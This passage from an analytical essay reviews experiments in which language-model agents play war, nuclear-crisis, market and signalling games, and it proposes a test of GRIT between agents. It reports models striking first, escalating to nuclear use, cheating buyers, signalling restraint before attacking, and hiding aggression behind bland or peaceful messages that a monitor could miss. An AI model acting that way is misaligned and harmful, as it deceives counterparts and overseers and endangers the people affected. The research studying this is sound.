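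One variation added a third agent, another told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, and the last let them post messages to a public log. Each of four models played 20 games of the original version and 20 of each variation, 320 games in total.

| Share of games ending in war | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
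| Gemini (Google) | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 began in the first period. As with a lock-out, an agent that is attacked can't retaliate, so waiting is dangerous if it expects an attack. GPT-5 gave this reason when it called attacking the "maximin, risk-dominant choice", meaning the one that avoids the worst outcome.

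The instructions also didn't specify whether payoffs add up over time. If they do, a long peace may be worth more than one successful attack. If only the final outcome counts, attacking is better whatever the other agent does. Sonnet wrote of keeping "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes" and never attacked in the baseline. So some of the gap between the models may come from how they read an incomplete description rather than from how much they value peace.

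When agents knew that the tenth period was the last, they often reasoned backwards. Nobody can punish an attack in the tenth period, so each agent should expect one then and strike in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Sixty of the 80 games ended in the first period, and only one lasted until the tenth. The patient exploiter in the earlier calculations waited for the last step because its victim kept cooperating. Two agents that foresee the ending don't have that reason to wait, so if firm B's lease has a fixed end date, the danger may come at the start of the lease.

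### Messages nobody had read yet

Non-binding public messages reduced the number of wars from 52 to 34. Chupilkin attributes this to signalling and reciprocity. But the whole reduction came in the first period, when wars fell from 51 to 33, and agents could not read each other's messages until the next period. After the first period, there was one war with messages and one without.

The reduction therefore can't have come from anything an agent read. Perhaps an agent that knows it has a public channel expects a friendlier counterpart, or thinks more about how its move will look. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four small models did read messages before acting, and their play generally became steadier and more cooperative.

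The messages also did not reduce the number of one-sided attacks. Games in which both agents attacked fell from 27 to 7, but games in which only one attacked went from 25 to 27. Because more agents held back when they could send messages, the risk of attack for each agent that held back fell from about 31% to 23%. That is still above 20%, the highest risk at which restraint was worthwhile for the security-seeker in the first section. These figures pool four very different models, however, and an agent facing Sonnet would have run no risk with or without messages.

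GPT-5 sometimes used the channel to propose that neither agent attack without announcing it one period ahead. This rule resembles the notice period that the cluster's operator could enforce, but here nobody enforced it, and an agent planning a surprise attack would readily agree to it. Nearly half of GPT-5's messages openly argued for attacking.

### A nuclear crisis and eight unused options

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave models a much wider choice. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, publicly signaled what it intended to do, and privately chose an action. The action didn't have to match the signal, and neither side saw the other's signal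 or action until both had chosen.

The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Eight were conciliatory, the mildest being a symbolic gesture of restraint. In more than 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight. The most accommodating action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. A losing model might use less force, but it never offered a concession. Osgood's opening steps would have been among the unused options.

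Payne offers two explanations. Training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or models may treat every concession as a disaster for their reputation, whatever their material position. If the cause is training, a developer would have to change the model, but if it is concern for reputation, a model might accept a concession that it could announce as part of a deliberate policy, as Osgood recommended.

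A third possible explanation is that the game rewards force. Territory shifts towards whichever side takes the more forceful action, and a large enough lead wins. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the two sides can't both benefit from restraint. Payne's scenarios add to the pressure, with allies who will defect if the leader appears weak in one, and "certain destruction" for failing to strike first in another. Reassurance is of little use in such a contest, which is close to the Deadlock that Evangelista found in the disarmament talks of the 1950s. The unused options are good evidence of how these models behaved under those instructions, but weak evidence of whether they would make a small, low-risk concession when peace was worth having.

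In the games without a deadline, being believed helped GPT-5.2 only when its opponent also preferred restraint. GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and mostly practised it. The other models believed it and escalated, and it lost all four games against them. When it played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, and the game ended nearly level.

### What deadlines changed

Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight deadline games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. Claude, by contrast, won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. These included a threatened first strike and a plot to overthrow the government, which might have made a model more aggressive even with unlimited time. Running the same scenario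 with and without a deadline would separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 held back for most of 18 turns while Gemini learned to discount its threats. On the nineteenth turn, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, and a random accident generated by the simulation escalated it to all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2's earlier restraint looks like mimicry, though it may have had no plan to deceive and may have changed course only once defeat was close. Gemini would have been equally unprepared with or without such a plan.

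Claude's signals followed a more regular pattern. At low levels of force, its action matched its signal 84% of the time. At middle levels, which ranged from a nuclear demonstration to a limited nuclear strike, it acted more forcefully than it had signalled 70% of the time. An opponent that trusted Claude because it had been honest when little was at stake would have misjudged it when the stakes were higher, which was Wheeler's objection to GRIT. Claude's opponents could compare its recent signals with its actions, but according to Payne they still failed to adapt.

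### Reputations that do not carry over

Knowing how a model behaved in one game might help B's agent predict its behaviour in another. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) looked for such consistency in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was catastrophic for them among hostile opponents. Anthropic's Claude played flexibly. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

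Payne sees similar personalities in the nuclear crises, but Chupilkin's results don't fit them. OpenAI's models were the easiest to exploit in the tournaments, but GPT-5 was the most warlike model in Chupilkin's games. A Sonnet model kept the peace in all of Chupilkin's baseline games, yet Claude Sonnet 4 escalated relentlessly in the nuclear crises. An agent's developer is therefore poor evidence of its type.

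Even a single model may respond inconsistently to the same situation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios, asking each question five times with the answer options in random order. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, which is roughly what we would expect if a model gave its usual answer 84% of the time. So if A's agent holds back once, B's agent might learn little about what it would do next time. Payne's 21 games are also too few to average out this much variation.

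Jensen and colleagues included "no escalation" among the possible answers, and one Gemini model chose it 58% of the time. It was also the most likely of the eight models to choose nuclear use, but did so in only 1.9% of its answers, so an agent like this would look peaceful in most short trials.

### How much depends on the prompt

Small changes to the instructions can have large effects. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested two changes that any user could make. It reused a wargame by Rivera and colleagues in which one model plays eight countries over 14 simulated days. The game scores each action from −2 for a conciliatory step to 60 for a nuclear attack.

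| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Less randomness in the model's output | 3.33 | 48% |
| A request to think privately about de-escalation before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

The request was under 50 words long. Adding a short summary of research on escalation in its place lowered the score by only 8%. The experiment used one small model, Mistral-7B, with ten runs for each change, so the percentages may not hold for other models. All eight countries also received the same request, so the results don't show how one conciliatory country would fare among seven unchanged ones, which is the situation GRIT is meant for.

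Instructions can also make models more escalatory. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland and three other parties in a dispute over Greenland. In the English-language games, escalatory moves made up 10.7% of choices with a neutral description and 28.6% when the description emphasised possible American coercion. All eight models became more escalatory, though by very different amounts. When the description emphasised international law and self-determination, escalatory moves made up 10.9% of choices. Adl and Williams treat this as evidence that legal framing restrains models, but the rate was no lower than with the neutral description. Because the legal description replaced the coercive one, the result also does not show that a reminder about the law would make a model less escalatory once it had been given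 the coercive description.

The data also require caution because, by Adl and Williams's own classification, a stand-in program produced the moves in 317 of the 2,572 English-language games. They treat the Danish and Chinese games, where the problem was far worse, as exploratory only.

Some of the models' explanations in these games sounded more peaceful than their moves. Playing the United States, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote "we invite dialogue within established frameworks", added that unilateral action remained an option, and chose a coercive move in the same round. Mistral Large 3 escalated while citing legal norms and told few detectable lies. A monitor that looked only for false statements could miss both cases, so B's agent would do better to compare A's words with its actions, as Osgood advised. Adl and Williams chose both examples from a selected group of games, so the examples don't show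 how common the pattern is.

How a question is posed can also affect the results. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), an aggressive strategy written by an older OpenAI model was the best reply to an aggressive opponent under one style of prompt and a losing choice under two others. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that the size of the payoffs affects cooperation, although in standard game theory multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change how players should act.

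Prompts, roles and payoff wording clearly account for much of how often these models attack. The 65% war rate comes from one prompt and four models, so it can't be used to estimate the chance of a lock-out. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable. For example, all four of Chupilkin's models started more wars when agents knew when the game would end. Role-play also makes the results harder to generalize, because a model that plays a Cold War leader may draw on what people have written about such leaders, and might behave differently while managing a queue of computing jobs. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently in identical roles, so the roles alone can't have determined the results. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't show that the models would be as aggressive in other settings.

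Sensitivity to the prompt is a flaw in the experiments, but it also affects reassurance between AI agents, because firm A writes its own agent's prompt. If 50 words can make an agent much less aggressive, firm A has an easy way to prevent a needless spiral. However, it could also delete those words after firm B has tested the agent.

### The missing test of GRIT

No published experiment appears to have run Osgood's full procedure between AI agents. Chupilkin's agents could only attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game, so they could not take small steps. Payne's models could take small conciliatory steps and send public signals, but they never took the steps, and the game gave them little reason to.

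A proper test of GRIT would start in the middle of a feud, since GRIT is meant to end feuds. Two agents might begin with ten rounds of slowing each other's jobs. In every later round, each agent would choose how much working time to put at risk and whether to exploit what the other had put at risk. An agent could retaliate after a small betrayal, but locking the other agent out would end the game. Some agents would have a security-seeker's payoffs and others an expansionist's. The instructions would give the payoffs in numbers and explain that they add up from round to round.

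A fixed program would play GRIT against these agents. Changing one feature of the program at a time would show which of Osgood's rules matter.

| Program | What a comparison with full GRIT would measure |
|---|---|
| GRIT without announcements | Whether announcements help when the steps are the same |
| GRIT that stops after one unreturned step | Whether persistence is worth its cost |
| GRIT with steps that never grow | Whether larger steps win more cooperation or only invite larger betrayals |
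| GRIT that never retaliates | Whether agents exploit a pacifist, as many students did |
| Tit-for-tat | Whether unilateral steps end a feud that copying would continue |

The main result should be the GRIT player's total payoff, because the rate of cooperation can be high despite a few ruinous betrayals. Detecting a change in cooperation from 50% to 60% with 80% reliability takes about 390 games for each program. That is far more than Lindskold could have run with students, but it is easy with software.

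The test would also need a deceiver. Nobody could detect a program that copied GRIT exactly until its betrayal, so the experimenters would learn more by giving a language model an expansionist's payoffs and letting it write its own announcements and choose when to strike. Its messages or choices might then give it away. It might also strike at the first small step, as most of Chupilkin's models did in their first period. Small steps would then expose expansionists better than the theory predicts, and the other side would lose almost nothing. The experimenters should repeat the games with a sentence added to the deceiver's prompt advising it to wait for higher stakes, because a hostile firm could easily add the same advice.

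To check that the results didn't depend on the story, the experimenters could describe the same payoffs as a dispute between states, a dispute over a cluster, and a game with no story. They could also have a person play firm B's manager, who would read the log every few steps and decide whether to change the agent's instructions. Osgood expected conciliatory acts to work on human minds, and games between models alone would not test that.

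## Language models sending and reading costly signals

If Firm A posts a bond, B's agent might trust it no more than if it had made a free promise. B's agent might also believe the free promise. Whether costly signals work between AI agents depends on whether agents send them when, in theory, they should, and whether they discount signals that cost nothing. Researchers have begun to test both in language models, though often older or smaller ones.

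### A market with optional warrants

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online market in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, plays ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. Each seller decides what quality to produce and what quality to advertise. The advertised quality determines the price, and buyers discover the true quality only after paying.

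| Sale | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly advertised | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Low quality, honestly advertised | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Low quality advertised as high | 6 | −4 | 2 |

In one version of the market, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, a seller could also attach a warrant to a listing by putting money in escrow, $8 for a high-quality claim. A buyer who received low quality could pay $1 to challenge the warrant and collect the stake. The stake costs honest sellers nothing, but a cheating seller loses $2 overall if the buyer challenges. If buyers challenge more than one in four false warrants, selling high quality honestly earns more than cheating under a warrant.

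Theory predicts that the ratings-only market collapses if buyers maximise their expected gains. Sellers would do best to fake high-quality claims, so buyers refuse all such claims and only low-quality goods are sold, for a total gain of 2 per sale. Warrants make possible a separating equilibrium in which honest sellers attach warrants to their high-quality goods, buyers refuse high-quality claims without one, and each high-quality sale produces a gain of 8.

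| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| High quality, honestly advertised | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Low quality, honestly advertised | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Low quality sold as high | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Total gain per sale | 5.6 | 6.7 |

The ratings-only market did much better than predicted, and the warrant market fell somewhat short of full separation. Buyers bought every unit on offer in both markets. Sellers in the ratings-only market cheated on 13% of sales, although theory predicts that they will cheat on every unit when everything sells, because nine fakes earn 54 a round and the four high-quality units a seller can afford to make earn 16.

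Warrants coincided with a large fall in cheating, but the penalty does not seem to have caused it directly. In the warrant market, cheats made an average of 84 from 14 false sales, the full 6 on each. The buyers' gains also match what they would have earned if no challenge had succeeded. Unless the accounts leave out penalties, no cheat lost a stake. Cheats may have left their false listings unwarranted, which is the best way to cheat buyers who buy everything, or buyers may have failed to challenge false warrants. Either way, the sellers may have been reacting to the description of the penalty in their instructions.

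The experiment also does not show whether buyers understood the signal. Buying a product advertised as high-quality is a mistake only if more than half of such claims are false, and in the ratings-only market fewer than one in five were. Even if none of the 14 fakes in the warrant market carried a warrant, refusing products advertised as high-quality without one would have been right only if honest sellers had put warrants on more than 96% of their high-quality units. Lei and colleagues do not report that percentage.

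Other changes to the market reduced cheating as much as the warrants did. When sellers could talk to each other and read a message about rising fees, a price war or debt, cheating in the ratings-only market fell to between 7 and 10 sales per run, lower than in the original warrant market. With the price-war message, adding warrants made little difference. The size of the warrant effect is uncertain because each condition was run only five times.

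### What sellers said and what they did

Lei and colleagues also questioned sellers in ratings-only markets every round, without storing the answers in the sellers' memory. In 23% of the answers, the seller said it would cut its prices to build a high rating quickly, "potentially to leverage it later". Sellers could not carry out this plan, which resembles mimicry, because the market did not let them set prices. The closest alternative was to deliver high quality under a low-quality label, losing 1 to please the buyer, and the sales totals show that no seller did this.

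Every seller also said that it would switch to low quality if the current round were the last. If all ten had done so to maximise profit, they could have listed 90 low-quality units in the final round. In the runs used to compare the two markets, sellers listed only about 10 to 13 low-quality units a round after the first round, so most did not do what they had said. Deception did appear more often in their written reasoning in the last three rounds. But low-quality units were most common in the first round, before any ratings were visible, whereas a seller waiting to exploit buyers would have sold high quality first and cheated later.

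### Paying to punish a stranger

In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (2016), Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested whether people trust those who pay to punish selfishness. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o agents in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*. One agent first watches a player keep all of a $10 endowment, and can pay $2 to take $6 from that player. Another agent, the chooser, learns whether the first agent punished the player and decides how much money to send it. The amount triples on the way, and the first agent decides how much to return.

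| | People | GPT-4o agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money sent to punishers | 62% | 50% |
| Share sent to non-punishers | 45% | 41% |
| Share returned by punishers | 45% | 55% |
| Share returned by non-punishers | 37% | 45% |

In both groups, punishers returned more and choosers trusted them more, although the difference in trust was about half as large among the models. The models showed this pattern only after the researchers added two prompts. One gave each agent a personality. Without it, every agent punished, so punishing revealed nothing. The other asked agents to consider what kind of person their partner was. Without it, choosers ignored the signal and sent about 48% to punishers and non-punishers alike, even though punishers still returned more.

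However, a chooser that cared only about its average payoff would have ignored the signal and sent everything to both punishers and non-punishers. The money triples, so sending it is profitable on average if the recipient returns more than a third of the tripled amount, and both groups did. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can make these agents react to a signal roughly as people do, but not that they can use one to make a better decision.

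The agents punished more often when they knew the chooser would learn of their decision (65%) than when it was private (49%), which is some evidence that they would pay to be seen punishing. But about three-quarters of the public punishment would probably have happened even if the decision had been private. GPT-4o may also have learned the human result in training, since Jordan's paper appeared in *Nature* years before the model's release.

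### Messages that cost nothing

Lorè and colleagues studied free messages using 19,200 pairs of agents. Four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played ten-round games against copies of themselves. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Snowdrift (in which being exploited is better than mutual defection) and Harmony (in which cooperating is best whatever the other player does). Half of the pairs exchanged one-sentence messages before each move.

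Messages reduced the rate at which players changed their move between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 42% to 72% of rounds. The effect varied with how the researchers described the game. Messages made play less steady in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and all five had social or team settings.

The high starting rate came mostly from two models, Qwen and Granite. Without messages, most of their players changed their move every round, even in Harmony, where one move is always better. Messages lowered the switching rate by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but only 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. Much of the overall effect therefore came from correcting this odd behavior in two small models.

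To measure the effect of the wording, the researchers replayed recorded games with the latest message replaced. The table shows how many percentage points each text reduced the model's chance of switching by, compared with no message. A negative number means the text made switching more likely.

| Text shown before the move | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
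| The model's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Irrelevant sentences ("The sky is blue") | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| The same sentences, labelled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Only Qwen did clearly better with its partner's real message than with unlabelled remarks about the sky. But it did just as well with its own words labelled as its partner's, which told it nothing about the partner's plans. This suggests that messages mainly made play more regular. The researchers did not ask the models what they expected their partners to do, so the experiment can't rule out that messages changed those expectations.

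Another replay suggests that the models do compare words with conduct. After a partner had made the cooperative move, a selfish message made Gemma 12 points more likely to switch than a friendly one did. After a partner had defected, the selfish message made it 24 points less likely to switch. Gemma seems to have reacted to mismatches between words and deeds, which is useful in a receiver but isn't the same as working out whether the sender had a reason to lie. Similarly, *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) found that models reacted to numbers from other agents, even when the numbers weren't presented as messages, but ignored random noise.

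### Claims that a receiver can check

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) gives more direct evidence on whether models discount free claims. In its game, a sender knows a set of facts, for example about a job applicant, and incurs a small cost for each claim it makes. The receiver can check some of the facts, also at a cost, and then has to estimate all of them.

The researchers also ran a version with free claims and no checks, in which Grok 4.1 Fast was the sender and GPT-5 mini the receiver. Grok invented and exaggerated much more, and GPT-5 mini became more suspicious, so at least one model discounts free claims. But in the main tournament, GPT-5 mini also rejected more true claims than any other model. A security-seeker could send such a receiver an honest, costly signal and still not be believed.

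GPT-4.1 mini, the worst receiver, made estimates almost as accurate as the other models' but spent two to four times as much on checks. Good senders tended to be poor receivers, so B's agent might be excellent at reassuring others but bad at judging their reassurances.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, bargain over groceries against copies of themselves. In some games, one side knew both price limits and the other knew only its own. Another model judged the informed side misleading and the uninformed side mildly credulous, yet the uninformed side got the better price. For instance, Opus 4.7 buyers who did not know the seller's limit took about 69% of the available gains. The tone of an agent's messages is therefore a poor guide to how easily others can exploit it.

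Training can make such exploitation easier. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to maximise its profit as a seller, and one version pushed the average price above what the item was worth to an untrained buyer, which bought it anyway. Another version, trained as both buyer and seller, made more aggressive offers but kept its messages as bland as before, so a receiver that watched the messages for signs of hostility would have missed the change.

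### Why a model might misread a signal

In most of these experiments, the same model played both sides. Two copies of GPT-4o might both treat a warrant as a sign of honesty because they were trained on the same texts. Their market could then resemble a separating equilibrium even if neither had considered what a cheat would lose. That convention would protect B's agent only until it met an agent whose principal had trained or instructed it to abuse the convention. Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes, so B's agent would gain little by asking another copy for a second opinion.

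Models may also be inclined to believe what they read. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) points to a tension between training a model to be a helpful assistant and asking it to compete, which makes the model especially sensitive to prompts and to other agents' behaviour. The evidence for a general tendency is mixed, though, because the bargainers were only mildly credulous and GPT-5 mini was too suspicious.

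Models' sensitivity to wording is better established. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, asked models to predict how much of a tripled investment the recipient would return. GPT-4.1's average prediction ranged from 30% to 45%, depending only on how the prompt described the investor. Since an investor needs a third back to break even, changing the description could turn a predicted loss into a predicted gain. Describing the investor as warm raised the prediction from 18% to 35%, while "competent" raised it only to 20%.

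An agent gives up nothing by calling itself warm. If B's agent shared this habit, firm A could influence it by introducing its own agent as kind and caring. But the researchers wrote the descriptions in this experiment, and a model might give less weight to a description an agent wrote about itself.

### Testing whether a model understands the incentives

A model can handle a costly signal correctly without reasoning about it, by drawing on economics textbooks that explain why bonds and warranties are credible. The instructions may also supply the answer. For example, Lei and colleagues told sellers that a warrant signals confidence to buyers, and reminded buyers that a seller offering one has something at risk.

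A better test would leave out such hints and change the payoffs so that the right response changes while the wording stays almost the same. The table uses the earlier figures for the cluster, where B's trust is worth 10 to a security-seeker and 16 to an expansionist that plans a lock-out.

| What A's agent does | An agent that works out the incentives | An agent that has learned that costly signals are credible |
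|---|---|---|
| Posts a bond of 20, with an 80% chance of forfeiture after a lock-out | Trusts it more | Trusts it more |
| Posts the same bond, with a 50% chance of forfeiture | Learns nothing, since an expansionist would post it too | Trusts it more |
| Deletes 12 credits | Trusts it less, since only an expansionist could profit by doing so | Trusts it more |
| Signs a "trust warrant" with no penalty for breaking it | Learns nothing | Trusts it more |

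The third case separates the two agents best because they move in opposite directions. The experimenters should give credit only when an agent is right about both versions in a matched pair, such as the two bonds. An agent that always trusts a bond would then score zero instead of half marks. The experimenters should also generate new payoffs for every game and give some bonds an unfamiliar name, so that an agent can't succeed by recognising the word "bond".

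*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) applies a similar idea to free messages. A sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver's guess to be too high by some amount, called the bias. In theory, the bias limits how much the sender can credibly convey. With a bias of 0.01, the sender can indicate which of seven ranges contains the number, but with a bias of 0.12, it can only indicate which of two. Two agents that understood the incentives should therefore communicate less precisely as the bias grew, even if their instructions were otherwise identical.

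Senders need a corresponding test. A security-seeking agent should post the first bond in the table when it would win B's trust, but not when B's agent already trusts it or will never learn of the bond. An agent that posts the bond in every case is following a habit. Lei and colleagues describe a follow-up in which sellers can also announce their plans for free, so that researchers can compare the effects of announcements and warrants. They have not reported results.

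The experimenters should also ask B's agent, in a separate conversation, how likely it thinks its counterpart is to be expansionist, and compare the answer with the probability that the payoffs imply. *Mind or Message?* (2026) similarly uses counterfactual questions to test whether a negotiating agent tracks its partner's preferences or only continues a plausible conversation. The experimenters should give more weight to the agent's move than to its answer, because GPT-4o's sellers all said they would switch to low quality in the last round and most did not.
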